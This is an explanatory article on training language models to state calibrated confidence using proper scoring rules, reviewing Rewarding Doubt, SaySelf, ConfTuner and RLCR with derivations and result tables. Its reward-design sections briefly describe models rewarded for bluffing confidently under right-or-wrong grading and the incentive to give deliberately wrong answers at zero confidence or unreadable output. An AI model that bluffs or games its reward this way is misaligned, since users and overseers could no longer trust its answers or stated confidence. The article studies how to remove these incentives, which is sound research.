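# Training Language Models to State Calibrated Confidence with Proper Scoring Rules

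## Confidence, calibration and proper scoring rules

A language model generates text one word or word-fragment at a time, drawing each from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. It answers factual questions just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so readers cannot tell from the wording how far to trust an answer. One remedy is to have the model write its confidence beside the answer, as the probability that the answer is correct or, for a forecast, that the event will happen. Researchers want this stated confidence to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims given 70% confidence should be true.

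Since 2024, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to state calibrated confidence, using proper scoring rules from forecasting theory. These rules give the best average score when the stated probability equals the true probability. The method needs outcome-resolved questions, such as trivia, mathematics problems or questions about past elections, for which a checkable answer or event supplies the training label.

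*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such output, in which three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, try to name the winner of the Oceanography Society's 2018 Jerlov Award. The winner was Annick Bricaud, and all three answered wrongly. The original model answered Lisa Levin with confidence 0.95. A version trained only to get answers right answered Laurence C. Smith with confidence 100 out of 100. A version trained with a calibration reward answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", noted that the name was not well known in oceanography, and gave a confidence of 0.25. One example chosen for a paper proves little, but it shows the purpose of the training, since a wrong answer does much less harm when it is stated with low confidence.

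### Why a reward of 1 or 0 pays for guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a question and produces several different responses, since its word choices are partly random; Damani and colleagues drew 32 per question. A program gives each response a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that responses with above-average reward become more probable and the rest less probable. Over thousands of questions, the model shifts towards the kind of output that gets the highest average reward. Nobody shows the model how to reach a good response, so what it learns depends heavily on exactly what the program rewards.

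The most common form of reinforcement learning for mathematics and question answering is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, while "I don't know" always gets 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, abstaining is never the best response under a grader that awards 1 or 0 and gives nothing for abstention. The paper compares the model to a student bluffing in an exam. The tests developers use to compare finished models create the same incentive, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined used this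 kind of grading. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the argument, appeared in April 2026.

More importantly here, the 1/0 reward ignores the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model writes a confidence q after its answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 whatever q is, so the expected reward is p, the probability that the answer is correct, for every q. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies this reward as proper only in a weak sense, because stating the true probability maximizes the expected reward but so does stating any other number. Training with this reward therefore doesn't correct inflated confidence.

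A penalty for wrong answers solves part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a threshold t, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. If the model has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model maximizes its expected reward by answering above the threshold and abstaining below it. Its choice then shows only whether p is above or below t. Eliciting p itself requires a reward that depends on a stated probability.

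### Scores that are best when the number is true

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. Let the stated confidence be q and the outcome be a, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared difference, (q − a)², and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Higher is better, and the score falls without limit as that probability nears zero.

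A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. For the Brier score the proof is short. An answer that is right with probability p costs (1 − q)² when it is right and q² when it is wrong, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Its derivative with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). That is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it, so q = p gives the lowest loss and nothing else ties with it. Multiplying out shows the same thing in a more useful form:

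expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the question, and no choice of q reduces it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the chance. The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), whose derivative with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is also zero only at q = p.

Take an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Brier if right | Brier if wrong | Average Brier (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
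|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.29 | −1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

When a model has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 improves its Brier score on the seven answers in ten that are right, but worsens its average from 0.21 to 0.25 (lower is better) because the other three are penalized much more. The Brier score gives the same expected penalty for overstating confidence by 0.2 as for understating it by 0.2. At this probability, the log score penalizes the overstatement more. Its penalty is also infinite for a confidence of 1 in a wrong answer or 0 in a right one, so training code has to prevent this, usually by clipping the confidence short of 0 and 1.

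A small change can make a proper scoring rule improper. Replacing the squared difference between q and a with the absolute difference makes the expected loss p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is linear in q. At p = 0.7, the loss falls as q rises, from 0.42 at the honest value of 0.7 to 0.30 at q = 1. A model trained on this loss would learn to state 100% confidence whenever its chance of being correct exceeded one half.

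The experiments described later use either the negative of the Brier score or the log score as a reward. Some add a reward for correctness, as in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method behind the 0.25 in the Jerlov example. The derivation above holds the answer fixed and lets only q vary, so it doesn't cover the new incentives that appear when the model also picks the answer.

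It may be unclear what p means for a question like the Jerlov one, because the answer has already been written and is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the objective probability is 0 or 1, but say that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. In practice, the averaging is over many questions. If a model's inputs and internal state do not distinguish between two sets of answers, it can only give both the same number, and the best number is the fraction of all those answers that are right.

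### Calibration is not informativeness

An average Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so researchers usually report separate measures beside it. One is expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting answers by confidence into bins, commonly ten. ECE is the average absolute difference between each bin's mean confidence and its fraction of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin, so lower is better. The result depends somewhat on the binning. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, while others divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width.

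Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence a model states would leave its AUROC unchanged but could make its ECE much worse.

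Suppose three models each answer 70% of a large set of questions correctly. The first states 70% confidence on every question. The second states 90% on half the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 50% on the rest, where it is right half the time. The third splits the questions into the same two halves but states 100% on the first half and 80% on the second.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
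|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 100% or 80% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. It has the same ECE as a calibrated model that states 90% on some questions and 50% on others. AUROC is the same for two models that give the same answers and rank the questions in the same order, even if one of them is badly overconfident.

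The Brier score registers both faults, and a standard decomposition shows how. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let group k hold a share wₖ of the answers, with stated confidence qₖ and fraction correct aₖ, and let a be the fraction correct overall. Then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum is reliability, the squared difference between confidence and accuracy within groups; despite the name, smaller is better. The second sum, which is subtracted, is resolution. It measures how much accuracy varies between groups, and more of it lowers the score. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the overall accuracy. Stating the overall accuracy every time gives exactly this score. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) make the same point informally in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, writing that the squared error combines calibration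 error with "sharpness". They also note that their binned calibration measure, a close relative of ECE, is not a proper scoring rule. A developer who trained on ECE alone could get a perfect result from the model that always states 70%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then had the model state its confidence. It answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37, an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.37. A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy would be 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, so reliability would be 0.37², or about 0.14. Uncertainty would be 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23, and resolution would be zero, giving a Brier score of 0.37. Their histogram confirms that nearly all the stated confidences lay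 between 0.9 and 1. Stating 63% every time would have cut the Brier score to 0.23 without any insight into individual answers, so a trained model has to get below 0.23 on this test before its score shows any discrimination.

The RLVR model's low ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, was luck. The model stated confidence between 85% and 100% on every dataset, and it was right on 90.8% of these questions. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it was right 12.4% of the time and its ECE was 0.88. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, on both.

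RLVR made calibration worse, as people often claim, but only on questions of a different kind from those used in training. Averaged over six other datasets, ECE rose from 0.40 in the original model to 0.46. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose towards confidences that were inflated to begin with. Older evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning can harm calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and clearly poorer calibration after it. Those histograms plot the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, which can differ from the confidence the same model states in words.

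### From weather forecasts to language models

Glenn Brier published the Brier score in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950 as a way to verify weather forecasts that gave a probability. Leonard Savage gave a general representation of proper scoring rules in 1971, in work on eliciting a person's probabilities. Philip Dawid's 1982 account of calibration also used a weather forecaster as its example. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days on which the forecast is t. For strictly proper scoring rules, papers on language models now usually cite the 2007 survey by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery.

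The first work on language models tested models that are now several generations old, but later experiments address the same questions. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 assigned to their answers were well calibrated and found that they clearly were not. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found good calibration in models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included the lettered options. For open questions, they used two other measures. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer it has proposed is correct. P(IK), for "I know", comes from an added output trained to predict whether the model will get a question right before it proposes an answer. When trained only on trivia, P(IK) could still separate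 mathematics and code questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but it was poorly calibrated on them.

Both of those probabilities are read from the model's internals. Lin and colleagues then trained a model to write its confidence as a number. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems to follow each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 61%". The label for each problem was GPT-3's average accuracy on problems of that type. The model stayed moderately calibrated on multiplication, division and questions with several right answers. Lin and colleagues called reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule the more principled approach, but they trained the model to imitate labelled examples because OpenAI's interface made that easier.

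### Two questions about a stated number

Everything defined so far helps determine whether the stated number matches how often the model is right, a question that enough checked answers can settle. Outcomes alone do not show whether the number reports the model's own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's "beliefs". Kadavath and colleagues worried that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model could answer it. They compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data, and each model's P(IK) was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect suggests self-knowledge, though it is not large.

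A model's "own uncertainty", or internal uncertainty, here means whatever in its internal state carries information about how likely it is to be right. Whether this amounts to a belief is disputed. The most common tool for finding it is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) to predict a property such as whether its answer is correct. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because the probe can do so little computation itself, its success suggests that the information was already in the activations in an accessible form. It does not show that the model uses this information when it states its confidence.

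A failed probe is harder to interpret. On the RLVR model's HotpotQA answers, Damani and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.55 from a linear probe, but 0.66 from a classifier built from a second full language model and given the same questions and answers. The activations may contain the signal in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Or the larger classifier may have judged independently which answers looked doubtful, in which case its score is weak evidence about the state of the model that produced them.

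Lin and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest explanation for their result, that GPT-3 had merely learned to associate big numbers and certain operations with wrong answers. They fitted a simple statistical model to such surface features and compared its squared error, in percent, with that of GPT-3's written confidence. The written confidence had a clearly lower error on multiplication and division, 12.7 against 17.7, but only a slightly lower one on questions with several right answers, 29.0 against 29.7. A linear probe on GPT-3 embeddings scored 14.0 and 31.2 on the same two sets, though the embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 tuned for a different purpose. They call the evidence that the model used features it already had "tentative", which seems right.

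Training with a proper scoring rule gives a model some incentive to base its stated confidence on internal uncertainty. If the model's internal state contains information about which of several answers that look equally hard is wrong, using that information raises resolution and improves the score. But a model that had learned well enough which topics and formats tend to produce errors would score the same on the training questions. The two methods can give different results off-distribution, because error rates learned from trivia don't cover an unfamiliar kind of problem, while confidence based on the model's internal state might still generalize to it.

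## Training only the confidence with a log score: Rewarding Doubt

The simplest way to use a proper scoring rule in reinforcement learning is to leave a model's answers alone and train only the confidence number it writes after each one. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this with the log score in *Rewarding Doubt*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers.

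### How the training works

The model first answers a question, and a program compares the answer with the accepted ones. On TriviaQA, the program counts an answer as right if enough of its words overlap with an accepted answer. Strictly speaking, the model learns to predict whether this program will accept its answer.

The question and the finished answer then go back into the model as fixed text, and the model generates only its confidence, a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right). Dividing this number by ten gives q. The reward is the log score, ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

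Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip q to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the penalty finite. On an eleven-point scale, this affects only 0 and 10. A wrong answer with a stated 10 then scores about −6.9 instead of minus infinity, while a wrong answer with a stated 9 scores −2.3. The printed formula for wrong answers has a minimum where it needs a maximum, so code that copies it would still compute ln 0, but the paper's prose describes the clipping correctly. With clipping, stating 10 has a higher expected reward than stating 9 only if the answer has more than about a 97.8% chance of being right, a stricter threshold than the 95% under a Brier reward.

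Rewarding Doubt rescales the rewards to run from −1 to 1 and gives −3 to any response in the wrong format. Without that penalty, a model could avoid a bad score by writing something the program could not read.

Freezing the answer matters because the log score depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer with confidence 0 earns as much as a right answer with confidence 10, so if the reward also trained the answers, the model could do well by giving answers that were sure to be wrong. Rewarding Doubt trains only the confidence, which removes this incentive. However, the answer and the confidence come from the same parameters, so training the confidence can change the answers by accident, and accuracy still needs checking.

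### Results on trivia

Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above. It answered 63.1% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.346, close to the 0.369 it would have had by always stating 10. After training, ECE was 0.023 and AUROC had risen from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy did not change. The model also stated a wide range of confidence levels, including low ones.

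| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Stated confidence after written reasoning | 0.307 | 0.638 | 62.7% |
| Five guesses, each with a probability | 0.161 | 0.667 | 60.2% |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.316 | 0.780 | 59.6% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
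| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Even before training, the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or word fragments) of its answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.780. Agreement among ten sampled answers separated them better, but the model's stated confidence did not reflect this information. Training largely fixed this, and the trained model needs only a token or two to state its confidence, while the agreement method needs ten full responses.

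The strongest competing method is the trained probe, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, which reads the activations at the model's 24th layer. Its ECE is slightly lower than that of Rewarding Doubt, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Rewarding Doubt has a clearly higher AUROC. The comparison is imperfect because the probe was used with an answer-only prompt that produced somewhat less accurate answers, so the two methods were evaluated on different sets of answers.

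Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the experiment on four more models.

| Model | ECE untrained | ECE Rewarding Doubt | ECE probe | AUROC untrained | AUROC Rewarding Doubt | AUROC probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.586 | 0.859 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.677 | 0.879 | 0.850 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.019 | 0.598 | 0.907 | 0.798 |
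| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.099 | 0.582 | 0.893 | 0.874 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.562 | 0.865 | 0.869 |

Every model improved greatly, but only the two Llama models reached near-perfect calibration. Qwen-2.5-3B has the best AUROC in the table but still has an ECE of 0.148. It ranks its answers very well by how likely they are to be correct, but its stated confidence does not match its accuracy. The log score has its optimum at perfect calibration, so training on this model must have stopped short of the optimum. A developer could probably correct much of this error after training by replacing each of the eleven confidence levels with the accuracy observed for it on a separate set of questions. The probe had the lower ECE on all five models, but the two methods used different prompts. This mattered a great deal on Qwen-2.5-3B, where the answers judged by the probe were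 right 25% of the time, against 42% for Rewarding Doubt.

Accuracy stayed roughly level. The largest change was on Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 66.6% to 65.0%, while Gemma-2-9B gained 1.4 points.

A harder test used QAMPARI, whose questions each have several right answers. The model lists every answer it knows and states a confidence after each one. Only about a quarter of the listed answers were right. Training on this task cut ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695. The probe had an ECE of 0.112 and an AUROC of 0.648. Another table in the paper gives an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.727 for what appears to be the same trained model and test, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large either way. The model trained only on TriviaQA also did better on QAMPARI than the untrained one, with an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.662.

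### Transfer to medical and everyday questions

Bani-Harouni and colleagues then tested the model trained on TriviaQA, without further training, on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MedQA, from medical exams, and CommonsenseQA.

| Test | Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Untrained | 0.448 | 0.508 | 50.7% |
| MedQA | Trained probe | 0.210 | 0.551 | 50.5% |
| MedQA | Rewarding Doubt | 0.115 | 0.665 | 51.6% |
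| CommonsenseQA | Untrained | 0.282 | 0.543 | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Trained probe | 0.482 | 0.537 | 71.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Rewarding Doubt | 0.293 | 0.639 | 71.6% |

Discrimination improved on both MedQA and CommonsenseQA, but stayed far below the 0.859 the model reached on trivia. Calibration improved only on MedQA. On CommonsenseQA, ECE was about 0.29 after training, roughly the same as before.

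Training changed the kind of error on CommonsenseQA even though ECE stayed the same. The trained model answers 71.6% of the questions correctly, so if its only error were overconfidence, its ECE could be at most 0.284, the value it would get by always stating 100% confidence. Its actual ECE is 0.293, so it must have been underconfident on some groups of answers. The trained probe's ECE of 0.482 is so far above its own limit of 0.289 that most of its error may be underconfidence. Both were trained on trivia, and both were underconfident on at least some easy everyday questions.

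One possible explanation is the question format. In open trivia, a blind guess is almost never right, so a model learns to state very low confidence when it cannot recall the answer. That confidence would be too low on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is right fairly often. It would be closer to the model's actual accuracy on MedQA, where the model is right only about half the time, so the good ECE there would be partly luck. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

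Bani-Harouni and colleagues respond to the CommonsenseQA result by noting that ECE ignores discrimination. They are right, but an ECE of 0.293 is still poor calibration. The higher AUROC helps a user decide which answers to check first, but a user who treats a stated "70%" as a probability is no better off than before training. Their abstract suggests that "general confidence awareness" emerges, which seems too strong for a model whose ranking of answers by confidence transferred moderately to two new datasets and whose calibration transferred to one.

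### Is reinforcement learning necessary?

*Rewarding Doubt* argues for reinforcement learning because the correct confidence labels can't be observed. The model should state the chance that its answer is right given its "internal knowledge state", but we can see only whether each answer is right or wrong. Training a model to imitate labelled examples requires confidence labels, so earlier researchers, including Lin and colleagues, constructed them. The faults in those labels then carry over to the trained model. Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule needs only to know whether each answer was right.

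Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already used both kinds of training in *SaySelf*, one after the other. They sampled 100 responses from Mistral-7B to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions and grouped similar responses together. The share of responses in the correct answer's group became the target confidence, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what the model seemed unsure about. After training Mistral-7B to imitate these examples, they applied PPO with the reward 1 − 2(a − q)². The constants do not affect which q is best, so this is a Brier reward. Unlike Rewarding Doubt, *SaySelf* trained the answer along with the confidence.

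Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage added little to the imitation stage. It reduced calibration error from 0.370 to 0.356 on HotpotQA and from 0.389 to 0.337 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They call this measure ECE, but their formula averages the absolute difference between confidence and outcome for each answer, without first grouping the answers. A perfectly calibrated model that always stated 70% would score 0.42 on it, so their figures are not comparable with the others here. They also tried a cruder reward that gave q, the stated confidence, for a right answer and −q for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is (2p − 1)q, so it is always best to state either the highest or the lowest confidence. With this reward, the error on HotpotQA was 0.613, close to the 0.63 that a model with the same accuracy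 would get by stating full confidence every time.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, showed that a model can learn from outcomes without either a constructed target or reinforcement learning. The key is that once a program has marked an answer right or wrong, the score of every possible confidence is known, including those the model did not write. When the model reaches the point where it must write a number, ConfTuner reads the probability it gives to each option from 0 to 100. Call the probability of writing the number i wᵢ, with the options rescaled to add up to 1. The loss is

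Σ wᵢ(a − i/100)².

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it wrote its confidence many times. Suppose that after a wrong answer, the model gives 80% probability to writing "90" and 20% to "50". The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70, and ordinary gradient descent lowers it by moving probability towards smaller numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available number nearest to the answer's chance of being right. If that chance is 66.7%, the model should always write 67.

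*Rewarding Doubt* has the same structure as ConfTuner but uses the log score instead of the Brier score. It uses PPO to estimate the average score over possible confidence numbers by sampling, while ConfTuner computes that average exactly. *Rewarding Doubt* is therefore wrong to say that supervised training requires an artificial target. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the general point that, when the label is known, training directly on a scoring-rule loss reaches the same optimum without the random variation from sampling. By this argument, reinforcement learning is needed when a system sees only the result of the action it took. It is also useful when the model writes out reasoning before its confidence, because a loss on the final number alone doesn't train the choice of words that led to it.

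ConfTuner's loss also doesn't train the model to write a confidence number in the first place, because it depends only on the relative probabilities of the numbers. Rewarding Doubt covers this with its format penalty. Li and colleagues added a term to ConfTuner's loss that kept Llama-3.1-8B close to its original output. Scores were worse without the term, which they attributed mainly to missing confidences and repetitive text.

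ConfTuner's training used 2,000 HotpotQA examples and took four minutes on four GPUs. Each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one GPU of the same type, but used many more questions. ConfTuner cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA from 0.480 to 0.041 and raised its AUROC from 0.688 to 0.738. On Qwen2.5-7B it only reduced ECE from 0.631 to 0.421, so the weaker results on Qwen models are not limited to PPO. A finer confidence scale helped a little. On Llama-3.1-8B, ECE was 0.061 with numbers from 0 to 9 and 0.041 with percentages. Accuracy fell in some cases, for example from 36.2% to 33.2% for the Llama model on HotpotQA.

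Li and colleagues did not compare ConfTuner with Rewarding Doubt, and direct comparisons for other systems disagree. *SanSi* (2026) trained a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, once with a supervised loss and once with a reward equivalent to the Brier score. Reinforcement learning gave the lower ECE in each of three runs (0.064 to 0.093, against 0.079 to 0.100), with accuracy within a point. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for stated confidence. CalibSFT, a supervised method, beat the reinforcement learning baselines on every calibration and discrimination measure, including on unfamiliar benchmarks. The scoring rule probably matters more than whether training uses sampling or a direct loss, since both approaches train the model toward the same number.

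Li and colleagues ran two further tests of ConfTuner that help show where the stated confidence comes from. In the first, the Llama model stated its confidence before giving its answer. AUROC, averaged over five datasets, fell only from 0.674 to 0.643, so much of the information the model uses is available from the question alone. In the second, they trained the same Llama model to state confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Llama's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own. A model can therefore learn to give fairly well-calibrated confidence in answers without access to the activations that produced them.

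## Training the answer and the confidence together: RLCR

Rewarding Doubt leaves a model's answers alone, so a developer who also wants better answers has to train for them separately. Damani and colleagues put both goals into one reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason about a question, answer it and state a confidence q. The whole response then gets the reward

a − (q − a)²,

where a is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the RLVR reward minus the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which rises from 0 to 1 as the stated confidence goes from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns −q², which falls from 0 to −1.

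### Why the likelier answer earns more

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that RLCR's correctness term removes the incentive to give answers that are sure to be wrong with confidence 0, even though RLCR also trains the answers. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence q equals the answer's chance of being right. Among answers with calibrated confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

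Both claims follow from the formula for the expected Brier score given earlier. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it disappears when q = p, leaving p², which grows with p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance and stating 0.3 would give only 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would give 0. The log score does not guarantee that the answer most likely to be right gets the highest average reward, because it has no lower limit.

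The theorem describes the best policy, which a model in training has not reached yet. Until the model's confidences are calibrated, the expected reward can be higher for the worse of two answers. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 1 has an expected reward of 0.20, while an answer with a 50% chance and a stated confidence of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.25.

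With this formula, the same increase in p adds more to the expected reward when p is already high. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Under RLVR, both add 0.10. RLCR therefore gives the model less incentive than RLVR to improve on questions it rarely gets right.

### Training with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for all responses to the same question. Standard GRPO then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues left this step out because it might weaken the signal from extreme miscalibration. The RLCR model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1. A separate reward for following this format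 has the same weight as the calibration reward.

The main experiment used a modified version of HotpotQA in which some questions couldn't be answered from the text. Each question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. In the modified version, a third of the questions kept both of those paragraphs, a third kept one, and a third kept neither, with eight paragraphs left in every case. The training set had 20,000 of these questions.

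One example question is about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, which none of the paragraphs give. The original model answered "Italian" with confidence 0.8, and the RLVR model answered "American". The RLCR model answered "French" with confidence 0.4, and noted that the paragraphs only showed him in French and Italian films. The expected answer was "Lithuanian-born French". The program requires an exact match, so it marks "French" wrong. Here too, the model learns to predict whether the program will mark its answer correct.

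A second experiment used 15,000 math problems with numerical answers, drawn from the large Big-Math collection. Damani and colleagues kept only problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved at most 70% of the time.

The RLCR paper compares RLCR with several ways of assigning confidence to the RLVR model's answers. The two that took the most compute were classifiers, each a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to judge whether an answer was right, one with a log loss and the other with a Brier loss. The others were a linear probe and the average probability of the answer's tokens.

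### Results after training on HotpotQA

The test questions in the next table came with all the necessary evidence. The off-distribution figures are averages over six other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Off-distribution accuracy | Off-distribution AUROC | Off-distribution ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
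| RLVR with log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLVR with Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RLVR with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLVR with answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost 0.9 points of accuracy, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Its Brier score was 0.21, against 0.37 for RLVR. Most of that gain came from setting the average confidence correctly, since a model that stated 62% every time would have scored about 0.24. Discrimination was better when the evidence was incomplete. On held-out questions with paragraphs removed, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.19, compared with a Brier score of about 0.25 for a constant confidence.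 The model seems to have learned to treat missing paragraphs as a reason for doubt.

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which left ECE at 0.31. Like the threshold penalties described earlier, this reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being right is above or below a cutoff.

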